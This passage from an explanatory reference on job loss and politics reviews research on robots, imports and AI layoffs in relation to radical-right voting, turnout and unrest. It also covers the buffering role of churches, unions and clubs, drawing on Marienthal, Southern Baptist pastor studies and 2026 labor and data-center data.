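Regional scores can hide differences between workers, because a robot that replaces a welder may raise an engineer's pay in the same town. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig therefore measured each person's risk in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), which covers 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015.

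The researchers estimated each person's risk from robots using the jobs someone with the same background would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. They did not use the person's current job, because a welder who had lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would look safe. People with higher scores were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and exposure to globalization. Some of those attitudes may result from losing work, in which case accounting for them would make the effect of robots look too small.

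Robot adoption seems to have reduced voter turnout in the United States. Chugunova and colleagues compared changes in turnout across counties from 2000 to 2016. One more robot per thousand workers lowered turnout in presidential elections by about one percentage point, so region A in the example would lose about 0.8 points relative to region B. Imports had no clear effect on presidential turnout and, if anything, raised turnout in House elections, which fits the earlier finding by Autor's team.

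The researchers estimate that robots reduced the total number of votes by about a million over each eight-year period. This estimate is rough because the method measures only how exposed counties changed relative to others, and robots could also have affected the country as a whole. An extra robot per thousand workers reduced the number of votes by about 13, while earlier research had estimated a loss of about six jobs, so many of the people who stopped voting must have kept their own jobs.

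The team also looked at more than 9,000 individual answers to a long-running national survey. People whose exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher were about 12 percentage points less likely to say they had voted in the last presidential election. Robots may not explain all of this very large gap. The exposure score depends on a person's age, schooling, sex, home region and father's job and education. The researchers controlled for several of these, but the score probably still reflects differences in social class, and working-class Americans vote less for many reasons.

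Robots and imports may have had opposite effects, despite reducing incomes by roughly similar amounts, because people see layoffs caused by machines as harder to prevent. In 2021 Chugunova and colleagues asked 835 Americans to read an invented newspaper story about factory layoffs. Some read that new machines had caused the layoffs, others that foreign competition had, and a third group that the company was reorganizing. Among those who read about machines, 49.5% said nobody could have prevented the layoffs, compared with 30.3% of those who read about foreign competition. In the machine group, 6% thought the federal government could have prevented them, compared with 21% in the foreign competition group.

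The experiment didn't show that anyone became less willing to vote, although people who think a loss is inevitable have less reason to vote about it, which could plausibly explain lower turnout. People in all three groups strongly agreed that voting was important, and those who had read about machines were more likely to say that politicians paid the issue too little attention. They may have been right, since campaigns bought fewer and cheaper television advertisements in regions exposed to robots, and the ones they did run were more likely to link jobs to trade. Perhaps people stopped voting partly because no candidate was talking about what had happened to them.

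Withdrawal and protest voting can also happen together. *The Political Fallout of Machine Tool Automation in the Mid-20th-Century United States* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2024) studies an earlier technology, machine tools that follow programmed instructions. Workers more exposed to these tools had less confidence in American institutions and felt less attached to the Democratic Party. In the South, turnout fell and third-party candidates gained votes.

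The choice of parties on the ballot may explain much of the difference between the continents. An angry Dutch or Austrian worker can vote for a radical-right party and expect it to win seats. For most of the years that Chugunova and colleagues studied, an American worker who disliked both parties had little choice but to stay home. If so, low turnout is weak evidence of calm, because some nonvoters would vote for a radical candidate if one appeared.

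### Do members respond differently?

Studies usually find that people with stronger local ties are less drawn to populists. Giuliano and Wacziarg (2020), in *Who Voted for Trump?*, found that Donald Trump did worse in 2016 in American counties with more civic, religious and sports organizations, and where people were more inclined to trust others. Boeri, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Populism and Civil Society*, studied Europe and Latin America and found that members of associations were about two to four percentage points less likely to vote for populist parties. That is a considerable gap, since such parties averaged only 10 to 15% of the vote. Trade union membership, however, had no clear effect.

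Langenkamp (2022) used four rounds of a large European survey to study friendship and companionship rather than formal membership. People with a stronger sense of belonging voted more often and were less likely to choose right-wing populists, but belonging had little to do with support for left-wing populists. If robots make people withdraw from politics, friends and neighbors might help keep them voting, though the study wasn't about robots.

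None of these three results shows that ties are a buffer. Members may be more content, better educated or more trusting than nonmembers whether or not there is a shock. In the equation at the beginning of this reference, the studies estimate *c*, the overall difference that institutions make, rather than *d*, the change in a shock's effect.

*Democracy in Hard Times* does estimate *d*. It combines European survey answers about voting with regional unemployment and membership in civic organizations, and it compares people in the same country and year. For far-right voting, the result comes to:

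*effect of unemployment = 1.15 − 3.10 × social capital*

The estimated association between unemployment and far-right voting is 1.15 minus 3.10 times a region's social capital score. In a region that scores 0.1, the association is 0.84, so higher unemployment goes with more far-right voting. It disappears at a score of about 0.37. At 0.5 it is −0.40, so higher unemployment goes with less far-right voting. The −3.10 estimate is nearly four times its margin of sampling error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a narrower definition of the radical right, the estimate is −1.66 and still significant.

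This is some of the best evidence that local associations can be buffers, but regions with many clubs may also have better local government or employers who avoid layoffs. The researchers partly addressed this by replacing membership with a measure based on historical family types, which a recent recession can't have changed. But old family customs could affect politics in other ways. It is also odd that unemployment reduces far-right voting in well-connected regions. People there may turn to left-wing parties or to the government for help, but the coefficients alone don't show why.

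### Friends like oneself, and officials who listen

In *Social Capital and Support for Populist Radical Right Parties*, Yang separated bonding, bridging and linking ties, which a count of memberships treats alike. Yang used a British household survey from 2014–15 to study support for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which wanted Britain to leave the European Union. The analysis covered 7,680 people across 326 English local authorities. Yang measured local change as the shift in employment and ethnic diversity between the 2001 and 2011 censuses.

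Yang found that in places with more reason for grievance, bonding ties strengthened the link between that grievance and support for the radical right, while bridging and linking ties tended to weaken it. The pattern held when Yang distinguished between UKIP, Conservative and Labour supporters. If this finding is right, two equally close-knit towns could react very differently to the same closure, depending on whether people also knew anyone outside their own group.

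In Yang's basic model, which doesn't account for local conditions, only linking ties made a clear difference, with a coefficient of −0.397 and a standard error of 0.050. The coefficients for bonding ties (0.071) and bridging ties (0.029) are too small to distinguish from zero. If these are logit coefficients, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, someone one point higher on the linking scale has about a third lower odds of supporting UKIP, which would reduce a 10% chance to 7%.

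A near-zero average is consistent with the claim that bonding ties amplify grievance. If close friends make no difference in thriving towns and some difference in declining ones, the average could easily be too small to detect, and researchers who reported only that average would wrongly conclude that bonding ties don't matter.

It's less clear what Yang's scales measure. The linking scale depends mostly on whether people believe that public officials respond to them and that they have some influence over politics, and much less on whether they take part in it. Someone who already supports UKIP will probably say that politicians don't listen, so UKIP support could cause the low score. A union secretary who can telephone the mayor has a much more practical kind of linking tie.

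The bonding scale combines racial similarity, economic similarity and trust in familiar people. In a village where everyone is white and earns about the same, a person could score high without having joined a club. This may explain why bonding looks harmful in this study, while membership looks protective in most other modern studies.

The amplifying effect is plausible. Van der Meer and Harteveld argue that economic and cultural conditions influence people by making them feel that their area is in decline, which predicts populist and nativist attitudes. Friends who all worked at the same plant would confirm that feeling for one another, while a friend who works at the hospital might not share it. Yang's survey comes from a single year, though, so it can't show whether people's friendships came before their politics.

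A shock can also destroy the ties being measured, which is a problem for all of these studies. *Unions and robots* argues that automation gives people who are still employed less incentive to join a union, and *Drinking Alone* links radical-right support in Britain to the closure of pubs. If imports shut both the factory and the social club, researchers who measure ties afterwards will find few ties and many angry voters, even if the club had no calming effect. It would be better to measure ties before the shock, as Satyanath's team did for German clubs in the 1920s. That study found that clubs helped the Nazis, so the buffering effect in the modern data may depend on stable governments and on what members hear in their groups.

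### Churchgoers and nominal Christians

Radical-right parties in Europe often say they are defending Christian civilization, yet they have struggled to win over regular churchgoers. Arzheimer and Carter (2009), in *Christian Religiosity and Voting for West European Radical Right Parties*, found that this was because religious voters were already attached to Christian Democratic or conservative parties, and that it had little to do with warmer feelings towards immigrants. Siegers and Jedinger (2021), in *Religious Immunity to Populism*, found that religious Christians in Germany were less inclined to support the country's main radical-right party, the Alternative for Germany (AfD).

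Tobias Cremer's *The Godless Crusade* (2023) helps explain the apparent contradiction. Drawing on more than 100 interviews with politicians and church leaders in Germany, France and the United States, Cremer argues that right-wing populists use Christianity as a marker of national identity that excludes outsiders, particularly Muslims. This appeals to people who call themselves Christian but rarely attend church. It appeals less to weekly churchgoers, who know a different Christianity and may hear a priest criticize populist parties.

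A survey that asks only about religious identity combines churchgoers and nominal Christians, who behave differently. If churchgoers are less likely than average to support a party and nominal Christians are more likely, Christians as a whole may look no different from anyone else.

Cremer thinks churchgoers resist right-wing populists only if they have another party they can vote for and their church leaders speak out. Much the same conditions mattered among German Catholics in 1932. In the United States, with two main parties and many pastors unwilling to criticize a Republican candidate, about four in five white evangelicals voted for Trump in 2016. So churchgoing alone isn't enough, and Europe's Christian Democrats may not hold their voters forever. If churchgoers resisted mainly because they were attached to a party, churches could lose much of their protective effect when that party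 declines, even if attendance holds steady.

None of this research shows what happens when a churchgoer loses a job. Regular attenders in Europe tend to be older, and many are retired, so imports and robots may threaten them less. A better test would follow churchgoers and nominal Christians from the same factory after it closed.

### Benefits, budget cuts and unrest

The evidence is mixed on whether public spending can calm people who are angry about lost income. Milner found that social welfare compensation did not seem to dampen the move towards the extreme right, but two other well-known studies suggest that public spending matters a good deal.

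*Austerity and Anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) compares government budgets with unrest in European countries from 1919 to 2008, counting riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions. These became more frequent after governments cut spending, while tax increases had little effect. Recessions could cause both the cuts and the unrest, but the link remained when the researchers looked at cuts that governments had made for other reasons. The count includes lawful protest as well as violence, so it is broader than unrest in the strict sense.

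Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) examines the welfare cuts that the British government began in 2010. The cuts covered a wide range of benefits and took far more money out of poor districts than rich ones. Support for UKIP then rose most in the places that lost the most. Fetzer also followed individuals over time, including tenants who lost part of their housing benefit because they had a spare bedroom. People affected by the cuts moved towards UKIP and became more likely to feel that politicians didn't care about them. Fetzer concludes that without austerity, Britain might well have voted to stay in the European Union in 2016.

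This evidence is stronger than a comparison of districts because it follows the same people over time. But the districts that lost the most in benefits were often the ones that had already lost their industries. Austerity may have compounded those earlier losses, and might have mattered less in places with a healthy economy.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Fetzer, like Ponticelli and Voth, studied government cuts, while Milner asked whether welfare spending softened a shock from another source. Families know how much they lose when a benefit is cut and which government cut it. They may not thank anyone for unemployment pay after a closure, because they are still worse off than before.

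Welfare spending can also look ineffective because it rises most where the shock is worst. Suppose unemployment rises by two points in one region and by eight in another. Benefit payments rise more in the second region because more people there qualify, and the far-right vote rises more there too. Comparing the two regions would make benefits seem useless, or even helpful to the far right, although the vote might have risen further without them. To avoid this error, researchers need a difference in generosity that the shock didn't cause, such as two similar regions where the law entitles people to different amounts.

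The studies also measure different outcomes. A cash payment might keep someone from joining a riot over food or rent without changing how they vote four years later. Money doesn't restore the standing that went with a skilled job, and unemployment benefits don't cover the many American factory workers hit by imports who kept their jobs but saw their pay stagnate and the young people around them go into other work.

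Cutting benefits during a wave of job losses is therefore likely to cause more trouble than raising them would prevent. The evidence that cuts cause trouble is fairly good. It is less certain that raising benefits has a smaller effect, since Milner's result may partly reflect that the hardest-hit places also received the most help.

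## Whether institutions survive job loss, and what follows when they close

A church, club or union branch can affect how people react to losing their jobs only if they keep going to it. Most research on imports and robots didn't track whether they did. Other researchers have studied this more directly, by following people who lost their jobs or comparing places before and after a church or pub closed.

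### A village without work

The best-known case is Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people that depended on a single textile mill. It had a workers' library, a theater group, sports clubs and active political parties. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), the mill and its subsidiary plants had shut by 1930, and by the autumn of 1931 three-quarters of the families lived on unemployment insurance.

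Researchers from Vienna began work there that autumn. Lazarsfeld (1932) explains in *An unemployed village* that they didn't want to turn up as reporters, so they made themselves useful by giving out clothes, running a sewing class and sending students to help organize the political groups. Meanwhile, they went through the library's records, counted club members and noted what people ate.

In their book *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found that people read less despite having far more time to read. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them and had just taken over another village's books. Most clubs also lost members between 1927 and 1931, and most newspapers lost readers between 1927 and 1930.

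| Organization or newspaper | Change in members or subscribers |
|---|---|
| German nationalist glee club | −62% |
| *Arbeiterzeitung*, a serious socialist newspaper | −60% |
| German nationalist athletic club | −52% |
| Social Democratic Party | −33% |
| *Kleine Blatt*, a lighter socialist newspaper | −27% |
| Children's Friends, a socialist group | −25% |
| Workers' Cycling Club | No change |
| Social Democratic cremation society | +19% |

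Cost doesn't explain most of these losses, because the clubs had cut their fees for unemployed members to almost nothing. The lighter newspaper also kept more of its readers than the serious one, even though it cost more than twice the serious paper's rate for the unemployed. Emigration doesn't explain much either, since only 60 people, about 4% of the village, had emigrated since 1930. It did affect the glee club, because many of its members were office staff who left as soon as the mill closed.

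In Marienthal, the organizations that kept or gained members offered practical help. The cremation society spared families the cost of a funeral. The cycling club helped with insurance, and most people could only afford to look for work elsewhere by bicycle. A Catholic group that ran a nursery school also grew. Groups that mainly offered company or a cause lost members, which counts against the idea that a sense of purpose keeps unemployed people in an organization. Indonesian families in 1998 seem to have joined Koran groups partly for similar practical reasons.

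Politics became quieter. Fist fights had been common after party meetings, but the worst incident of the 1932 election campaign was the destruction of a few posters. The Social Democrats won 80% of the vote in 1929 and 79% in 1932, while the combined share of the Communists and other small parties rose from 3% to 6%. People informed on their neighbors more often. The authorities received nine anonymous reports of someone working while drawing relief in 1928–29, three of them unfounded, and 28 in 1930–31, 21 of them unfounded. There was also kindness, and one man wrote in his diary that a neighbor had offered his children soup.

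The researchers judged that 70% of families were "resigned". They kept a tidy home and looked after their children, but had no plans and expected nothing. Another 23% were "unbroken" and still had hopes and looked for work, while 7% had given way to despair or neglect. In an early report, Lazarsfeld put the last group at 39%. The book gives a similar figure, 36%, for the hundred families the team visited first, who most urgently needed help, so the early figure probably describes them and not the whole village.

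Marienthal saw a great deal of withdrawal and hardly any unrest. The clubs don't explain much of the calm, since it grew as they emptied. One simple explanation, from Tilly's theory, is that people who no longer meet can't easily act together. Relief payments probably helped keep the peace too. Lazarsfeld found that the "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month and the "broken" 23. Because relief shrank the longer someone was out of work, he expected many of the resigned to break down eventually.

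The Marienthal study ended too early to show whether the calm lasted. The Nazis had just opened a branch in the village. In a 1971 foreword, Lazarsfeld wrote that the Nazis in Germany probably owed some of their early success to taking unemployed men into barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training. He gave no data for this, but if he was right, a resigned village may stay quiet only until somebody offers its people something to do.

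The team had also arrived after some of the most energetic people had left, and 47 of the 60 emigrants were under forty. Lazarsfeld later admitted that the sampling was probably never very good. Clavey argues in *Resiliency or Resignation* (2019) that admirers of the study have largely overlooked its political origins. The researchers came from Social Democratic Vienna, so they may have been especially struck by workers who had lost interest in politics. The membership counts and library records are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on anyone's impressions.

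### Laid off once, absent for years

Marienthal was one village in a depression. In *Job Displacement and Social Participation* (2008), Jennie Brand and Sarah Burgard studied ordinary layoffs in a much richer place. They used a survey that had spent more than 45 years following people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. The study covered 4,373 of them, according to the University of Michigan's *Burgard and Brand's work finds social toll for job layoffs*. Those who had lost a job even once through a layoff, restructuring or closure were 35% less likely to take part in community life than those who never had.

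Other figures from the study suggest that 35% is at the top of the range. Among people at risk of losing their jobs between the ages of 35 and 53, those who kept their jobs were 1.2 to 1.5 times as likely to take part, depending on the activity, so displaced workers were about 17% to 33% less likely to. The gap remained at age 64, long after most displaced workers would have found other work.

Youth and community groups lost the most people, followed by churches and church groups. Professional associations were the least affected, perhaps because people needed them to rebuild their careers. Political groups had no statistically significant decline. If that difference is real, people who were laid off would leave congregations but stay in politics, and those still in touch with an organization would hear mainly from political ones. But few people belong to political groups, so the survey may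 have been too small to detect a decline. In Marienthal, where nearly everyone was political, the parties lost members too.

Workers who lost their jobs between the ages of 53 and 64 didn't withdraw from community life. Brand suggests that they could call it early retirement, and that many of their friends were cutting back on work anyway. This fits the finding that unemployed people become happier once they count as retired. Embarrassment may therefore be what keeps younger workers away, and a church or club could help reduce it.

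Lost income and low spirits explain very little of the withdrawal. Brand thinks laid-off workers stop giving their time because they feel society has broken its side of a bargain. That is plausible, though such feelings are hard to measure decades later. The survey's main strength is that it records what people did both before and after they lost their jobs, so its results don't simply reflect unsociable people being laid off more. Its main weakness is that everyone in it finished high school in the same state in the same year. They also belonged to a generation that joined a lot of groups, so they had more to drop out of.

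This seems to contradict the rise in churchgoing among Americans hit by the farm crisis and the housing crash. A shared crisis may be easier to bear in company, because nobody has to explain why they are short of money, but in Marienthal almost everyone lost their work together and still stayed at home. Timing may matter more, since people could go to church for help during a crisis and drift away over the following years, when the help runs out or they no longer need it. No study seems to have followed the same workers closely enough to find out.

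### Do robots make people less religious?

Automation might also weaken churches even if no one loses a job. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, start from the idea that people turn to religion partly for practical help, such as a cure or a good harvest. If machines seem able to solve those problems, people have less reason to pray about them. Jackson and colleagues think AI has a stronger effect than ordinary science because people see it as less bound by the laws of nature.

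One study compared the number of industrial robots in 68 countries between 2006 and 2019 with the share of people who called religion an important part of their daily lives, using surveys of about two million people. Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots and hardly changed in countries with few. The study also examined 110 American metropolitan areas, using data from more than a million people, and found a similar decline where the number of robots was growing fastest.

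Places where robots spread are also changing in many other ways. The researchers adjusted for income, phones and electricity in the country comparison, and for income and how often people moved house in the American one. But their statistical model failed when they tried to let the effect of unemployment change over time, so some of the American decline could reflect lost jobs rather than a change in how people think about machines.

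Evidence on individuals comes from a New Zealand survey that asked people repeatedly about their jobs and beliefs between 2009 and 2020. People whose jobs scored one standard deviation higher for AI exposure had 45% lower odds of believing in God. If half of the people in average jobs were believers, about 35% would be believers in the more exposed jobs. However, the score measured how important programming was to the job, and programmers may have been less religious to begin with. Among people who answered at least six times, the odds of belief were only about 2% lower when their own exposure increased.

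Jackson and colleagues also surveyed 238 employees of an Indonesian food manufacturer that was introducing AI. Employees who used AI more in one week were less religious the next, after adjusting for how religious they were at the start. A week is a short time for faith to fade, and a busy week at work might have had the same effect.

In the experiment, 1,371 people read about either advances in AI, such as ChatGPT, or scientific findings, such as how photosynthesis works. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the reading had strengthened their religious conviction. Those who read about AI gave answers 0.7 points lower. But no group read about neither, so the science texts may have raised people's conviction while the AI texts left it unchanged. A believer might, for example, see God's design in photosynthesis and nothing religious in a chatbot.

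These studies make a link between automation and religious decline fairly plausible, but the evidence that one causes the other is thin. We can also learn little from them about people who lose their work, because none of them followed anyone through a layoff. A laid-off welder may pray more even as a programmer's faith weakens. The welder's church needs enough people to come on Sunday to stay open, but Jackson and colleagues mostly measured how people felt about religion.

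### A pastor's death and a pastor's conviction

To learn what happens when a church closes, researchers need closures unrelated to the local economy. Kashner and Pienkny (2025), in *Churches and Local Economies*, looked for them in the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Each Southern Baptist church owns its building and hires its own pastor, and no bishop can send a replacement. Many have only one pastor, so losing him can force the church to close.

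Kashner and Pienkny traced when each pastor in the denomination's 1970 directory died, then compared each county where a pastor had died with up to five similar counties in the same state. On average, the pastor's zip code lost nearly one church after the death. They made the same comparison for 125 convictions of pastors for sexual abuse, collected by the *Houston Chronicle*. A conviction didn't necessarily close the church, but the share of local Baptists who attended every week dropped by nearly 20 percentage points and stayed low.

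The table gives the changes in the surrounding county. The ranges are there because the paper's own summaries differ slightly.

| Outcome | After a pastor's death | After a pastor's conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in the labor force | Down 0.3 to 0.5 points | Down 0.6 to 1 point |
| Unemployment rate | Up 0.3 to 0.4 points | Up 0.3 to 0.4 points |
| Opioid deaths per 100,000 people | No detectable change | Up 1.0 to 1.2, from 4.8 |
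| Democratic share of the vote | No detectable change | Up 1 point |

Kashner and Pienkny attribute the rise in unemployment to people losing contacts at church, where members hear about jobs and recommend one another to employers. After a pastor's death, people in the county also reported fewer social visits outside church and less bowling. The fall in employment was concentrated among white residents and among men.

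On this account, a conviction has a further effect because it makes people doubt what the pastor taught. Southern Baptist churches tend to preach hard work and abstinence from drugs, and their members mostly vote Republican. When a church loses its authority, some people stop following its teaching, which would explain why drug deaths and votes changed only after convictions. House prices within a mile of the convicted pastor's church also fell by about 15%, which would make it harder for a laid-off homeowner to sell and look for work elsewhere.

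The effects on employment look too large, however. After a pastor's death, counties had about ten fewer Southern Baptists per 1,000 residents, but other churches gained about eight, for a net loss of about two churchgoers per 1,000. Over the same population, three to five people per 1,000 left the labor force. Kashner and Pienkny suggest that friendships built around one pastor may be hard to replace at another church, but it is difficult to see how losing so few members could push even more people out of the labor force.

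The timing is also puzzling. The employment figures begin in 1990, so the deaths that matter most for this result came about 20 years or more after 1970. By then many of these pastors must have retired or moved to another church, and it isn't obvious why a former pastor's death would cause a church to close. Using the 1970 list has the advantage of not picking out churches that were already struggling with an elderly pastor, but something else that happened in those counties may explain part of the effect.

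Timing is a simpler possible explanation for the contrast between deaths and convictions. Most of the pastors' deaths came before 2006 and most of the convictions after 2008, when opioids were killing far more Americans. A church that lost its members in the 1990s might have had less effect on overdoses because fewer of these drugs were around.

Still, the study points to a serious danger for a town that is losing jobs. If church contacts help people find work, a church closure worsens unemployment, which makes it harder to keep the remaining churches open.

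### Lost company or lost belief?

Researchers can also study the loss of churchgoing through the repeal of American Sunday-trading laws. In a version of their study called *Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion*, Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom (2023) also examine timing. Weekly churchgoing began to fall in the late 1980s, most sharply among middle-aged white people without a college degree. Deaths of despair among middle-aged white Americans began to rise above their earlier trend in the early 1990s and were already 17% above it by 1996, when the opioid painkiller OxyContin went on sale.

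Giles and colleagues estimate that the fall in churchgoing could explain about 40% of this early rise in deaths. After the repeals, a drop of roughly 10 percentage points in weekly attendance was accompanied by about two more deaths per 100,000 people a year. Attendance later fell by another 10 points among middle-aged white people without a degree, so that second drop might have caused two of the five extra deaths per 100,000 in the mid-1990s.

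The 40% figure is rough because the estimated fall in attendance after the repeals is uncertain and could be due to chance. If the true fall were five points instead of ten, each lost churchgoer would account for twice as many deaths, and the share explained would be 80%. Either way, the risk to any one person is small. By the researchers' estimates, about one in 5,000 of the people who stopped going every week died as a result each year.

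Their version also better addresses alcohol, the main rival explanation. The repealed laws had banned most kinds of Sunday work and trade, and states often regulated alcohol separately. Earlier research on the same repeals found that heavy drinking rose only among people who had been religious beforehand. If Sunday beer sales had caused the harm, heavy drinking should have risen among other people too.

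When attendance fell, people seem to have lost company rather than private faith. The share of Americans who prayed every day stayed about the same, and The Economist notes that private prayer was not linked to fewer deaths of despair. The Institute for Family Studies' *Did the Decline in Religiosity Cause Deaths of Despair?* makes a related criticism, that attendance measures social connection at least as much as religion. If so, a choir or a union branch might protect people equally well. Oostrom is doubtful, and SciTechDaily quotes her as saying that nothing has yet replaced what religion provided to many people.

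This fits badly with the Southern Baptist results. If company kept people alive, opioid deaths should have risen after pastors died and churches closed, but they didn't. They rose only after convictions, which damaged people's trust in the church. Yet when Giles and colleagues looked at abuse allegations against Catholic priests, they found no consistent effect on deaths. The studies cover different periods and causes of death, which may explain some of the disagreement. The link with the Sunday laws was clearest for suicide, while the Baptist study looked at opioid deaths. So far, the evidence that losing a church can harm people is stronger than the evidence on why it does.

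### How people vote after a closure

Voters have moved in different directions after losing a meeting place. After a Southern Baptist pastor's conviction, the county moved one point towards the Democrats and turnout stayed the same. In Britain, Diane Bolet's *Drinking Alone* found more support for UKIP in districts that had lost community pubs, particularly where people were poorer.

Bolet sees a pub's closure as a sign to local people that their way of life is disappearing, a theme radical-right parties are quick to raise. The closure doesn't discredit any particular politics, because pubs have no creed. But a scandal in Southern Baptist churches, which teach their members how to live, seems to have weakened the conservative views that went with that teaching. If this reading is right, researchers need to know what people heard in a place before they can predict the effects of losing it.

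Both results are about voting and are not evidence about riots. Pubs also tend to close where customers have less money, so hardship could cause both the closures and the UKIP support. And a count of closures in a district doesn't show whether the people who changed their minds had drunk in the pubs that closed. They may have been regulars who missed their friends, or people who passed a boarded-up pub every day and concluded that the area was in decline.

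### Fewer members, fixed costs

American churches and unions would enter a new wave of job loss with far fewer members than they once had. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 9.9% of employees were union members in 2024, about half the 1983 rate of 20.1%. In private companies, the 2024 rate was 5.9%.

Kashner and Pienkny cite Gallup polling showing that the share of American adults who belonged to a church fell below half in 2020, for the first time in eight decades. Southern Baptist membership fell from a peak of about 16 million in 2006 to 12.7 million by 2024. Kashner and Pienkny also report that the share of people who go to church at least monthly fell from over 60% in 2008 to around 45% in 2023. Other surveys find much lower attendance, so the decline is more reliable than the exact percentages.

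The wider decline may have paused. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who call themselves Christian fell from 78% in 2007 to a little over 60% by about 2019, then stayed roughly level through 2024. The share could start falling again as older people die, because young adults are much less religious than their grandparents. It also doesn't measure church attendance, since people can call themselves Christian for years without going to church.

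Job loss probably wasn't the main reason for the religious decline. Giles and colleagues cite research that attributes it to politics, especially in the 1980s and 1990s, when liberals and moderates with weak ties to their churches left because they disliked the religious right. Changes in income don't seem to have mattered much. So a church can lose members even while the local economy is healthy, leaving it with little to spare when layoffs come later.

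A small congregation can close long before most of its members are out of work, because its main costs don't shrink when its income does. Suppose 100 households each give $1,500 a year to a church, for a total of $150,000, and the church spends $130,000 on its pastor and building. If 20 households lose their income and stop giving, the church takes in $120,000 and can no longer pay its bills, although four out of five households are still earning. A Catholic diocese might cover a parish's shortfall for a few years. A Southern Baptist church has no diocese above it, so it would have to find the money itself or ask for help.

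American unions are even more vulnerable to job loss, because membership usually comes with the job. When a plant closes, a union local can lose its members, dues and employer on the same day, and its hall may close soon after, as happened in the steel towns.

Outside funding would solve only part of this problem. In Marienthal, the workers' nursery school closed because nobody could pay the teacher, and a modest grant would have kept it open. But people stopped borrowing books from the library even though it was free and had more books than ever.

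## Churches, unions and public anger in the present AI transition

By the end of 2026, AI had not caused the mass layoffs that many people expect, but it had already met opposition. AI systems could do a good deal of the programming, writing and analysis that companies pay graduates to do, and were still improving quickly. American voters were rejecting data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, and a pope had written at length about machines and unemployment. Churches and unions are therefore deciding how to respond before most of their members have lost anything.

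### Few layoffs and little hiring

The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected it to gain more than 90,000, as Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. Unemployment was only 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. But the labor force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by a million over the year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The number of unemployed fell by about 900,000 in the same period, so the number with jobs must have fallen slightly too.

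An aging workforce and lower immigration probably explain most of this. However, laid-off workers who give up looking for work are also no longer counted as unemployed, and these totals can't show how many did so. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so people had reason to be unhappy about money whether or not AI had affected their jobs.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes the most direct count of AI layoffs. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports the firm's finding that employers cited AI for 121,401 of the job cuts they announced between January and October, about a fifth of the total. That is roughly seven in every 10,000 people in the labor force, and only 1,265 of the cuts came in October. The count could be too high, because employers choose which reason to give, and investors may prefer hearing about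 AI to hearing about falling sales. It could also be too low, because a company that stops replacing people who leave doesn't announce anything.

Economists at Goldman Sachs expect companies to keep hiring few people and laying off few through 2027, with more displacement in later years. They warn that the full effect may not appear until a recession. In past recessions, routine jobs disappeared quickly and didn't come back.

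The US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Labor Day Statement 2026* (2026) says that young people have felt the most impact from AI so far and are also the most anxious about it. Unlike a worker laid off in a plant closure, a graduate who never gets a first job has no workmates to lose touch with and no union to leave, so studies of laid-off workers may be a poor guide to how that graduate will react.

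### Fear for jobs and anger about bills

In August 2025, 71% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they worried AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a survey for the retirement company TIAA, published in October 2026, 40% of respondents and 51% of Generation Z considered AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans. These figures don't measure anger, since people can worry about AI without blaming anyone for it.

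The anger is easier to see in local politics. About seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data center built in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026, and 40 of them went against development.

Much of this opposition is about electricity, water and the cost of living more generally, and would exist even if AI never replaced any workers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* summarizes a study for Virginia's legislature, which estimated that growing demand for power could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly costs. The study also found that data centers were paying their full share under current rates, so the concern for households was more about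 future bills than a current subsidy. In West London, data centers had taken up much of the grid's spare capacity, and some housing developers learned that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. In 2024, a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data center because the company hadn't accounted for the effect of climate change on the local water supply.

Fear for jobs adds to the opposition, but a vote against a data center doesn't show the voter's reason. Comparing towns could help identify the main worry. If it is work, opposition should be strongest where many residents do office jobs that AI could take over, and if it is bills, where electricity prices have risen most.

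Campaigning against a data center is lawful politics, not unrest. It may make unrest less likely, because residents have a specific demand and can win it by vote. That could change if their victories have little effect. J.P. Morgan strategist Stephanie Aliaga noted that efforts to slow construction before the election had either been temporary or struggled to advance. Oberschall would expect the risk of violence to rise if people win a vote and the data center is built anyway.

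### Threats and attacks

Violence over AI has been rare, and the best-known cases don't seem to have been caused by job loss. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that the company linked to a man once associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. A few days later, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old and said he had written about AI wiping out humanity.

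These were apparently the acts of individuals, so they are evidence of extremism but not of unrest, which is collective. Their motives also differed, ranging from opposition to a local building to fear of human extinction. Three cases are far too few to show whether a church or a union would have made any difference.

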